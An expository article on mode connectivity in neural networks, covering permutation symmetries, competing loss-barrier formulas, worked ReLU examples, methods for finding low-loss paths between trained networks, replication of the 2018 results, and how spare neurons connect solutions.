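# Mode connectivity, parameter symmetry and the structure of neural network solution space

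## Parameters, functions and loss barriers

Two neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data, usually reach about the same accuracy with very different parameters, the numbers set by training. Averaging their parameters usually produces a network that performs badly. Yet the first network can often be changed gradually into the second along a curved path, with good performance at every step. Mode connectivity is the existence of such a path.

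This topic belongs to the study of loss landscapes, the surfaces formed by plotting a network's error against its parameters. According to Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), researchers long expected these landscapes to be rugged, with isolated low regions, many of them poor. Then two groups independently found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that much of the remaining separation comes from the arbitrary order of the neurons inside a network. After a suitable reordering, they proposed, loss should stay low even along the straight line between two trained networks. If they are right, the landscape is much simpler than it looks, and researchers can average separately trained networks, which would be useful in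 distributed training.

### A network as a point in parameter space

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Its building block, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons stand in layers. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. A network with one hidden layer computes

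f(x; θ) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs and σ applies the activation function to each neuron separately. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, written θ. A network with k parameters corresponds to a point in a k-dimensional parameter space.

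The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on a set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a target output. A formula scores the discrepancy between the target and the network's output, and the loss is the average score. For mean squared loss, the score is the squared difference. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Researchers also report the error rate, the share of examples that a network gets wrong.

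Training starts from random parameters, called the random initialisation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a few examples, finds the direction in parameter space in which the loss on them falls fastest, and moves the parameters a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 274,000 parameters, for 63,000 steps. The examples arrive in random order, often with random alterations, and Frankle and colleagues call this randomness SGD noise. Two runs can therefore differ in their initialisation, their SGD noise, or both.

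Each point in parameter space gives one function, but many points give the same function. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) attribute a significant part of this redundancy to parameter symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's output the same on every input. Since the loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, points that give the same function have the same loss.

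### Modes, paths and sublevel sets

A mode is a low-loss solution that training has reached. A path between two modes θ_A and θ_B is a continuous curve γ(t) with γ(0) = θ_A and γ(1) = θ_B. Every point on the path is a network with its own loss. The simplest path is the straight line (1−t)θ_A + tθ_B, along which each weight changes at a constant rate from its value in A to its value in B. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) defines two solutions as mode connected along a path if the path has no loss barrier. If the straight line between them has no barrier, they are linearly mode connected.

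Sublevel sets give a way to define connectedness without specifying a path. The sublevel set at level λ is the set of all θ with L(θ) ≤ λ. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, calls such a set connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve inside the set. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a straight path of low loss. A winding valley can have connected sublevel sets at every level even though the straight line between two of its bends crosses a hill.

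Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, show that if the sublevel sets of the loss are connected at every level, then every strict local minimum is also a global one, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one. The converse is false, because a landscape can have several separate minima that are all global, in which case its low sublevel sets are disconnected. Freeman and Bruna point out that this can happen when a landscape has a discrete symmetry, and neural networks have such symmetries.

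A basin, as Entezari and colleagues use the word, is a set of solutions connected to one another by straight lines along which the loss stays low. The word has an older meaning in "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which descent reaches the same minimum. The two kinds of basin need not coincide.

### Three formulas for the height of a barrier

A loss barrier is the amount by which the loss along a path rises above the loss at its endpoints. This definition is ambiguous when the two endpoints have different losses, and at least three formulas are in use for straight-line paths.

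Frankle and colleagues take the highest value on the line and subtract the mean of the two endpoint values:

max over t of L((1−t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

They wrote it for the error rate. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), a paper on aligning the neurons of two networks, applied it to the loss, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses it.

Entezari and colleagues compare each point on the line with the matching mixture of the endpoint losses, and take the largest excess:

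max over t of { L((1−t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1−t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }

Their reason is that a loss which changes linearly from a worse network to a better one should not count as a barrier. The first formula counts it as one, with a height of half the difference between the two networks' losses. *REPAIR* (2022) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) use the second definition.

The third formula looks at one point only. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, report the excess at the midpoint:

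L(½θ_A + ½θ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Suppose the loss is 0.10 at one end of the line, 0.35 halfway along, 0.42 at three quarters and 0.30 at the other end, and varies linearly between these points.

| Formula | Calculation | Barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum minus the endpoints' mean | 0.42 − 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Maximum excess over the interpolated endpoint losses | 0.42 − 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Excess at the midpoint | 0.35 − 0.20 | 0.15 |

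The first two differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, so they agree when the two networks have equal loss. The midpoint value is never larger than either of them and, unlike them, can be negative. In practice it is usually close. Entezari and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.0001 between the midpoint and the true maximum, so they reported midpoint values to save computation. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) also note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that barriers typically peak at the midpoint.

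So numbers from different papers probably fail to match more because of what goes into the formula than because of the choice of formula. Frankle and colleagues mostly report error rates on test data, Entezari and colleagues the loss on training data, and Lim and colleagues the loss on test data. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, while cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a barrier of 0.5 in one is not equivalent to a barrier of 0.5 in the other. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) objects that, even in the same unit, the usual barrier is an absolute quantity that takes no account of how hard the task is. For example, ten extra errors per hundred images is a much larger relative increase for a network that made two than for one that made forty.

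Points along the line can also perform better than the endpoints. Kiss and colleagues aligned the neurons of networks before interpolating between them, and found that test accuracy rises slightly near each end before it drops towards the middle. The gain averaged 0.18 percentage points for ResNet-20 at sixteen times its usual width. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar dip in the loss. Where the dip occurs, the paper measures the barrier from the bottom of the dip, which gives a larger value than any of the three formulas would.

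Whether two networks have "no barrier" between them depends on the threshold used. Frankle and colleagues sampled 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted anything under 2% additional error as connected. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual threshold as the sampling noise in the loss estimate, but they use a looser standard, calling two networks "essentially linearly connected" if a reordering significantly lowers the barrier.

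So far the paths have been straight lines. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) allows paths of any shape and defines the barrier as the lowest peak loss over all continuous paths between two endpoints, measured above the higher endpoint. In the invented example, the straight line peaks 0.12 above its higher endpoint, so this barrier is at most 0.12, and it could be zero if another path avoids the rise. Showing that such a barrier exists requires ruling out every possible detour, which no finite sample of paths can do.

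### Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two of them trade places and take their incoming and outgoing weights along, the next layer receives the same sum as before. In matrix form, let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W₁ by P from the left reorders its rows, that is, the neurons. The reordered network has

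W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

with b₂ as it was, and its output is

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The first step works because σ acts on every neuron in the same way, so reordering before or after applying it gives the same result. The second works because PᵀP is the identity matrix, so Pᵀ undoes the reordering by P. The equality holds for every input x and any weights. Every ordinary network with hidden layers has these permutation symmetries, though other parameter symmetries also exist.

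A layer of width d allows d! orderings of its neurons, and the numbers for separate layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total for a plain network with three layers of width 512 at about 10³⁴⁹⁸. SGD is equally likely to reach any of these orderings, because random initialisation draws the weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution. Ainsworth and colleagues write that the choice among the equivalent settings is "determined only by random seed". Even two runs that learned exactly the same function would almost never have their neurons in the same order.

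### Two neurons trading places

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what reordering does to the landscape. It has one input, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ relu(w₁x) + a₂ relu(w₂x)

The data are two examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1, and the loss is the mean squared error. In setting A, the input weights (w₁, w₂) and the output weights (a₁, a₂) are both (1, −1). The network then computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, so the loss is zero. The first neuron is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones.

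Setting B is the same network with its neurons swapped, so the input weights and the output weights are both (−1, 1). The function is still f(x) = x and the loss is still zero. But all four parameters have changed sign, so A and B lie on opposite sides of the origin, at a distance of 4.

On the straight line from A to B, write s = 1 − 2t. The input weights at t are (s, −s), and so are the output weights. The output is therefore

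s relu(sx) − s relu(−sx) = s · sx = (1 − 2t)²x

and the loss is [1 − (1 − 2t)²]². It is 0 at t = 0, 0.5625 at t = ¼, and 1 at t = ½, where all four parameters are zero and the network outputs nothing but zero. After that it falls back to 0. All three formulas give a barrier of 1. Averaging the outputs of A and B would have given x, the right answer. Averaging their parameters wipes the function out.

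A curved path can do only slightly better. On any path from A to B, w₁ changes continuously from 1 to −1, so it must be zero at some point. At that point the first neuron contributes nothing on either example. The second is a single ReLU neuron without a bias, so it outputs zero on at least one side of the origin. The network therefore outputs zero on at least one of the two examples, where the target is 1 or −1. The squared error on that example is 1, so the mean over both examples is at least 0.5.

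There is also a path that goes no higher:

1. Reduce a₁ from 1 to 0. The network loses the example x = 1, and the loss climbs from 0 to 0.5.
2. Move w₁ from 1 to −1. The first neuron has no outgoing weight, so nothing happens to the output.
3. Both neurons now respond to negative inputs only. Shift the output weight of −1 gradually from the second neuron to the first. The sum stays the same, and so does the loss.
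4. Move w₂ from −1 to 1, again without effect.
5. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. The loss falls back to 0, and the network has arrived at B.

The barrier in Baturin's sense is therefore exactly 0.5. For any level below that, A and B lie in different pieces of the sublevel set. (A third neuron would remove the barrier altogether.)

Freeman and Bruna give a similar example with two inputs, data in two clusters and two hidden ReLU neurons. Their two settings also differ only by swapping the two hidden neurons. This swaps the rows of the 2×2 matrix W₁ and flips the sign of its determinant, so every continuous path between the settings passes through a point where the determinant is zero. The mean squared error there is at least ½, although it can be arbitrarily small at both ends. They argue that for any ReLU architecture one can construct data that a network and its reordered copy both fit perfectly,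 even though no path of zero loss connects them.

A and B are separate solutions by every measure of the landscape, but they compute the same function. Two trained networks separated in this way may instead compute different functions. Entezari and colleagues give two reasons why the landscape has so many minima. Symmetry repeats a single function at many points, and large networks have enough capacity to fit the training data with functions that behave very differently on other inputs. A high barrier between two trained networks is compatible with either explanation, so even when training runs end far apart with high loss between them, they have not necessarily learned different functions.

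## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks

The older view that minima are isolated rested partly on the high loss along straight lines between them, and partly on the number of local minima, which can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Plots also made minima look isolated. A plane is a very thin slice of parameter space, so a valley that leaves the plane and comes back elsewhere can look like two separate pits. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss on the plane through three separately trained copies of ResNet-164, an image classifier with 164 layers, and the plot showed three pits that looked isolated.

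### A string of intermediate networks

Freeman and Bruna had already looked for such valleys in 2016, both by proving a theorem and by searching for paths. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that any two parameter settings with loss at most λ are joined by a continuous path on which the loss never exceeds max(λ, ε), where ε shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider. But the guaranteed rate is extremely slow, because ε is of order m^(−1/n) for width m and n inputs. For 32 × 32 colour images, n is 3,072, so halving a bound of this form takes 2³⁰⁷² times as many neurons. Low-loss paths between networks of realistic size therefore have to be found by search.

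Their search, Dynamic String Sampling, builds a path out of trained networks:

1. Train two networks from different random initialisations until both have a loss below some threshold L₀.
2. Take the network halfway along the straight line between them, and train it until its loss is below L₀ too.
3. Check the straight lines from this new network to its two neighbours. Wherever the loss still exceeds L₀, insert another network in the same way.

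If the search finishes, the string of networks certifies that the two endpoints are connected below L₀. If it doesn't, nothing follows.

Freeman and Bruna connected pairs of networks on every task they tried, except one they had built as a counterexample. The tasks included fitting polynomials, recognising handwritten digits, predicting the next word, and classifying CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the length of each path by the distance between its endpoints, so a ratio of 1 means the path is straight. As the loss fell, this ratio stayed low until some threshold and then grew roughly as a power law. For handwritten digits it was still very low near the best accuracies of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the paths were already strongly curved at a modest test accuracy of 80%. Garipov and colleagues are more critical, writing that the method struggles to reach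 even 80% on CIFAR-10. It remained open whether low-loss paths exist between good image classifiers.

### Training a single bend

Garipov and colleagues got by with one intermediate point. They train two networks from different random initialisations, freeze them as endpoints θ_A and θ_B, and place an adjustable point θ_C between them. This point is itself a full set of network parameters. In a polygonal chain, the path runs straight from θ_A to θ_C and then straight on to θ_B. In a quadratic Bezier curve, θ_C pulls the path towards itself without lying on it:

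γ(t) = (1−t)²θ_A + 2t(1−t)θ_C + t²θ_B

The bend starts at the midpoint of the straight line, where the loss is usually very high. Training then moves it:

1. Draw a value of t uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the parameters γ(t), and run a batch of training examples through the network that has them.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at γ(t), multiply it by the weight that θ_C has in γ(t), and move θ_C a small step downhill.
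4. Repeat until the loss stops improving.

For the Bezier curve, the weight in step 3 is 2t(1−t), so the bend is moved most by networks near the middle of the path and hardly at all by those near the fixed ends. An epoch (one pass through the training data) usually takes less than 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training.

This procedure lowers the average loss over t rather than the highest loss, so a narrow spike in loss could remain. Garipov and colleagues therefore evaluated each finished path at 121 evenly spaced points. The table gives the highest test error they found on CIFAR-10, in per cent. VGG-16 is an older type of classifier, and the other two are residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers.

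| Network | Endpoints | Straight line | Chain with one bend | Bezier curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 6.87–7.01 | 90.00 | 7.28 | 7.01 |
| ResNet-158 | 5.56–5.74 | 80.00 | 7.35 | 6.24 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 4.49–4.56 | 66.60 | 10.38 | 4.83 |

The VGG-16 at the centre of the straight line does no better than guessing among ten classes, which gives an error of 90%. Training loss peaks at 2.57 on that line but never exceeds 0.045 on the two curves, compared with 0.04 at the endpoints. On the chain in the last row, every sampled network classifies the whole training set correctly, yet the test error more than doubles, to 10.38%, at the worst point. The search uses only training data, and low training loss along a path doesn't guarantee good test performance.

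The results carried over to other tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the test error of ResNet-164 rises from about 24.4% at the endpoints to 26.1% on the Bezier curve, and to 98.8% on the straight line. For a recurrent network that predicts the next word, the test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rises from 79 to 84 on the curve and to 616 on the line.

The low-loss curve between two networks is not unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, changing only the random seed. Both bends started at the midpoint of the line between the networks and ended up 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

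Garipov and colleagues also show why near-constant accuracy on its own would prove very little. In a ReLU network with n layers and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside many networks), one can multiply all the weights by a number t between 0 and 1, and the biases of layer i by tⁱ. Since relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for positive c, this multiplies the output of layer i by tⁱ and the final scores by tⁿ. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. Any two networks of this kind can therefore be connected by shrinking the first to the origin and then growing the second from it, and at every point except the origin the accuracy is at least that of the worse endpoint. The training loss rises a lot along this path, however, because the scores shrink to almost nothing. The trained curves keep the loss low as well, and they pass through networks whose predictions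 differ usefully from those of the endpoints.

### An elastic band between two minima

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths at the same time with a method from molecular physics. They look for the path with the lowest peak:

p* = argmin over paths p from θ_A to θ_B of { max over θ on p of L(θ) }

The highest point on this path is a saddle point, like a mountain pass between two valleys. The saddle's height above the higher endpoint is the barrier in Baturin's sense. Nobody can compute the path exactly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Draxler and colleagues approximate it with a nudged elastic band.

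The nudged band is a chain of networks, called pivots, that starts out on the straight line between the two trained networks. It moves the pivots using only the part of the downhill force that is perpendicular to the chain, and uses springs only to space them along it. If the full downhill and spring forces acted on the pivots, weak springs would let them slide away from the pass, where the path needs close sampling, and stiff springs would pull the chain straight, across regions of high loss. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked well everywhere, so they dropped the springs and respaced the pivots at every step.

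When a chain has few pivots, the loss can still rise between two neighbouring ones. The automated version, AutoNEB, therefore evaluates the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours after every cycle of optimisation. It inserts a new pivot where the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two pivots by more than 20% of the range of losses along the path. A run has 14 such cycles and takes about as much computation as training the network once.

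AutoNEB can get stuck on a path that is higher than necessary. To get round this, Draxler and colleagues use the fact that paths can be joined end to end:

L*_AC ≤ max(L_AB, L_BC)

Here L_AB is the peak (the highest loss) of a path already found from A to B, and L*_AC is the lowest possible peak between A and C. Suppose the path from A to B peaks at 0.03 and the path from B to C at 0.05. Then some path from A to C peaks at no more than 0.05, even if a direct search between them found only a path that peaks at 0.4. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture. Nine paths that join all ten into a spanning tree give an upper bound on the lowest possible peak for each of the 45 pairs. Their program then repeatedly removes the path with the highest peak from the tree and tries to reconnect the two pieces with a lower one.

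The table shows some of their results. DenseNets are classifiers in which each layer also feeds many later layers, and CNN-12 is a shallow network with 12 channels. The "peak" values are the highest on each path, averaged over the paths in the tree.

| Data and network | Training loss at minima | Training loss at peak | Ratio | Test error at minima (%) | Test error at peak (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
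| CIFAR-10, CNN-12 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 1.2 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 7.0 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0101 | 0.0808 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 27.7 |

In the last row, the training loss at the peak is eight times the loss at the minima, while the test error rises by only 1.4 percentage points. The ratio is hard to interpret because the loss at the minima can be arbitrarily close to zero. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and all the peaks for deep networks are far below these values.

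Draxler and colleagues also make a more telling comparison, between the peak training loss on a path and the loss during ordinary training. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, the training loss drops below the path's peak only at epoch 205 of 266. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it does so at epoch 71 of 136, so the worst network on that path fits the training data about as well as one halfway through training. "Essentially no barriers" describes the deep networks on CIFAR-10 better than it describes ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Still, all these peaks are upper bounds, and a better search could lower them.

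### From paths to volumes

Different bends can connect the same two networks, so there may be a whole region of suitable bends. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) looked for such regions in the form of simplexes. A simplex generalises the triangle to any number of dimensions. Three corners span a triangle, four a tetrahedron, and k + 1 a k-dimensional simplex.

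They start with trained networks and add connecting points one at a time. Each trained network forms a simplex with the connecting points, and the simplexes share those points, so the whole structure hangs together. To train a new connecting point, they draw five networks at random from the structure and minimise

(average loss of the five networks) − λ log V

where V is the volume of the structure. The volume term stops the new point from collapsing onto the earlier ones, and λ sets how much volume counts against loss. With two trained networks and one connecting point, the structure is just Garipov and colleagues' chain with a bend.

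Benton and colleagues added connecting points between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the eleventh point, the volume of the resulting structure collapsed from a maximum of about 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴, so they conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. To check the structures, they drew 25 networks from each, and every one classified more than 98% of the training set correctly. That is a looser standard than the nearly perfect training accuracy along Garipov and colleagues' curves. Ten dimensions is very few compared with the number of parameters, but it is only a lower bound. Benton and colleagues also suggest that all the solutions found by standard training lie in a single connected volume, though their most intricate example joins only seven trained networks.

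### Do the 2018 searches hold up?

In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) reran both 2018 methods and got much worse results. They found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues sets the random seed to 1 by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks with the same initialisation. For such a pair, the cosine similarity between the two networks' weights in each layer ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. For a pair trained with different seeds, it was close to zero. When they tried to connect the pair with different seeds using a Bezier curve, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15.

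Tian and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the method cannot connect truly independent networks. The failure concerns one pair of networks, and the faulty script is written in PyTorch, whereas Garipov and colleagues state that they ran their curve-finding experiments in TensorFlow. Even so, the rerun means that the 2018 curves need independent replication.

They also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, with the original code and settings. The training loss on the four paths peaked at 0.52, 1.65, 0.54 and 1.54. The published average is 0.032, but it covers only the paths in the spanning tree, which keeps the best ones. Draxler and colleagues' program tries each of the 45 pairs at most once and needs nine low paths for its tree, so at least one run in five must have succeeded. At that rate, four failures in a row would happen about 41% of the time.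 The rerun is therefore compatible with the 2018 table, but it also means that a single failed run of AutoNEB is very weak evidence of a barrier.

Tian and colleagues' own method walks from one network to the other in small steps:

1. Move the weights of some layers slightly towards their values in the destination network.
2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have their original variance. Without this step they would shrink, since averaging two unrelated sets of weights with equal variance halves the variance.
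3. Train briefly until the loss is back below a threshold, rescale again, and repeat.

The choice of which layers to move matters most. Moving all of them at once works for a small digit classifier but fails for ResNet-18, so the method starts with a few layers and adds the others in stages, generally from input to output. Tian and colleagues tested at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures, including a small transformer, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. With extra tuning, they found a path for ResNet-18 on which it never exceeds 0.006. They also checked the straight lines between consecutive steps and found no spikes in loss. As with the Wide ResNet chain, the test loss can rise along the path even when the training loss stays low.

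### Beyond image classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) adapted the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match photographs with their captions. They changed the order of the layers to suit each design and replaced SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They connected one pair of networks for each model. The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model, where AutoNEB reached 0.17, and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP, where AutoNEB reached 6.69.

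The diffusion model's training loss stayed low along the path, but its test loss rose to 0.15 before ending at about 0.04. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the path and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The intermediate networks generally scored worse than the endpoints, although their training loss was about the same.

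Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting a set of examples. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) trained pairs of small networks on a one-dimensional equation with two losses, one measuring how far the network is from satisfying the equation and the other a physical energy that the solution minimises. With both losses, they found a high barrier on the straight line between the two networks and a flat quadratic Bezier curve around it. They say that the two solutions lie in the same basin, but they use "basin" for solutions joined by any low-loss path, straight or curved. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses Tian and colleagues' method to connect independently trained networks that had learned addition modulo 97.

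### Low paths and typical points

A low-loss path between two trained networks puts an upper bound on the loss barrier between them, provided the loss doesn't jump between the sampled points. It doesn't show that low-loss points are common in the region the path crosses. In Garipov and colleagues' method, the bend in the path has as many parameters as the network itself, and training adjusts all of them to keep the loss low. The path could therefore run through a broad low-loss region or a very narrow one, although the low-loss volumes found by Benton and colleagues are evidence against the narrowest regions, at least for VGG-16. The path also doesn't show that every low-loss point is connected to the two networks.

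There is also evidence that ordinary training rarely follows these paths. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured the curvature of the loss along low-loss paths and found that it rises systematically away from the endpoints. The loss stays nearly constant along the path but rises more steeply to either side. SGD noise constantly moves a network off the path, and where the sides are steeper, the noise and the gradient together push it back, on average, towards the flatter region near an endpoint. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier and argue that it keeps training close to the solution it has reached, even when a nearly flat path connects that solution to another.

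## How spare neurons join separate solutions

In the two-neuron example, every path from setting A to its reordered copy B climbs to a loss of at least 0.5. A third neuron with an output weight of zero removes this barrier, because two kinds of move leave the network's output the same on every input:

- If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weight can change freely. Such a neuron is idle.
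- If two neurons have the same input weight, output weight can shift from one to the other, as long as the sum stays the same.

Seven of these moves swap the first two neurons:

| Move | Input weights afterwards | Output weights afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start at A, with the third neuron idle | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 1. Set the third neuron's input weight to 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
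| 2. Shift output weight from the first neuron to the third | (1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 3. Set the first neuron's input weight to −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 4. Shift output weight from the second neuron to the first | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 5. Set the second neuron's input weight to 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 6. Shift output weight from the third neuron to the second | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
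| 7. Return the third neuron's input weight to 0, arriving at B | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The network computes f(x) = x at every point on this path, so the loss stays at zero.

Draxler and colleagues make the same argument for XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The textbook solution has two neurons in its first hidden layer, which they call Alice and Bob. Any path that swaps them misclassifies at least one input. Adding a helper neuron, Charlie, allows the swap at zero loss. Charlie becomes a copy of Bob, Bob becomes a copy of Alice, Alice becomes a copy of Charlie, and Charlie is removed. A second layer of two neurons would also make a zero-loss path possible, so the spare capacity can come from depth as well as width. Draxler and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Ballard and colleagues, who found that high barriers in a network with three hidden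 neurons disappeared when they added more.

### Freeing a neuron by merging two

If no neuron is idle, one can free a neuron by merging two others, usually at some cost in loss. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, build a path from a minimum to a reordered copy of it in this way:

1. Pick two neurons in the same hidden layer and reduce the distance between their incoming parameters in small steps. After each step, train everything else until the loss stops falling.
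2. At distance zero, the two neurons compute the same thing. Shift output weight between them until they have equal shares.
3. The two neurons are now identical, so swapping them changes nothing. Retrace the path with their roles exchanged.

Brea and colleagues call the halfway point a permutation point. The gradient there is zero, and the point is either a local minimum or a saddle with at most one direction of downward curvature. If it is a saddle, they call it a permutation saddle.

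Merging one pair of neurons is enough to reorder the whole layer. Once two neurons are identical, shifting all of one's output weight to the other leaves the first idle, and the moves in the table can then produce any ordering without raising the loss further. The barrier between a solution and its reorderings within one layer is therefore no higher than the peak on the merging path with the lowest peak. In the two-neuron example, merging leaves what is in effect a one-neuron network, whose best possible loss is 0.5, the same as the barrier found earlier. The peak may come before the permutation point, since Brea and colleagues can't rule out a higher saddle on the way there.

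They tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 25 neurons each. After training a network on handwritten digits, they used its own outputs as the new targets, so that the loss started at zero. In most cases the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, and it rose less in wider networks. Training accuracy fell only slightly. However, they chose pairs of neurons that were already similar, and merging an arbitrary pair could raise the loss more.

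### One extra neuron in each layer

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) describe exactly how one spare neuron changes the set of solutions. They assume that a network with r hidden neurons has a single zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings, and that no narrower network reaches zero loss. They also assume a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Under these assumptions, the r! orderings of the solution are isolated points, and adding one neuron joins them all into one connected set.

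For r = 2, there are two isolated solutions. At width 3, the connected set consists of 12 flat pieces. In six of them, one neuron is idle and its input weights are free; there are six because there are 3! ways to assign the two useful roles and the idle one to three neurons. In the other six, two neurons have the same input weights and divide the output weight between them. Each piece meets two pieces of the other kind, so the 12 pieces form a closed ring. The seven moves in the table go halfway round such a ring, with one piece for each move. (The example uses ReLU, but the moves work for any activation function.)

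For r = 3, there are 60 pieces at width 4. In a deep network, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough to connect the solutions. The total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each layer, so two hidden layers that each grow from three neurons to four give 60 × 60 = 3,600 pieces.

Every point in this set computes the same function. The theorem therefore connects a solution to its own reorderings, but separately trained networks usually differ by more than a reordering. In Draxler and colleagues' deep classifiers, the sets of test images misclassified at two minima overlapped by at most 70%. Şimşek and colleagues prove that their set contains every zero-loss point, but only for data that cover the whole input space and for a special class of activation functions that excludes the standard sigmoid. With a finite training set, other functions can also reach zero loss.

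A connected set of solutions can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks to imitate a network of width 4, starting from 50 random initialisations. Networks of width 45 consistently reached a global minimum, but networks of width 5 did so in only a fraction of the runs. Saddles may explain the difference. Solutions of a network that is one neuron too narrow reappear in wider networks as flat pieces made up of critical points. With few spare neurons, these pieces far outnumber the pieces of the solution set. For r = 100 and one spare neuron, the paper's asymptotic formula gives a ratio of about 25 to 1 for each such solution. With many spare neurons, the pieces of the solution set outnumber the pieces made up of critical points.

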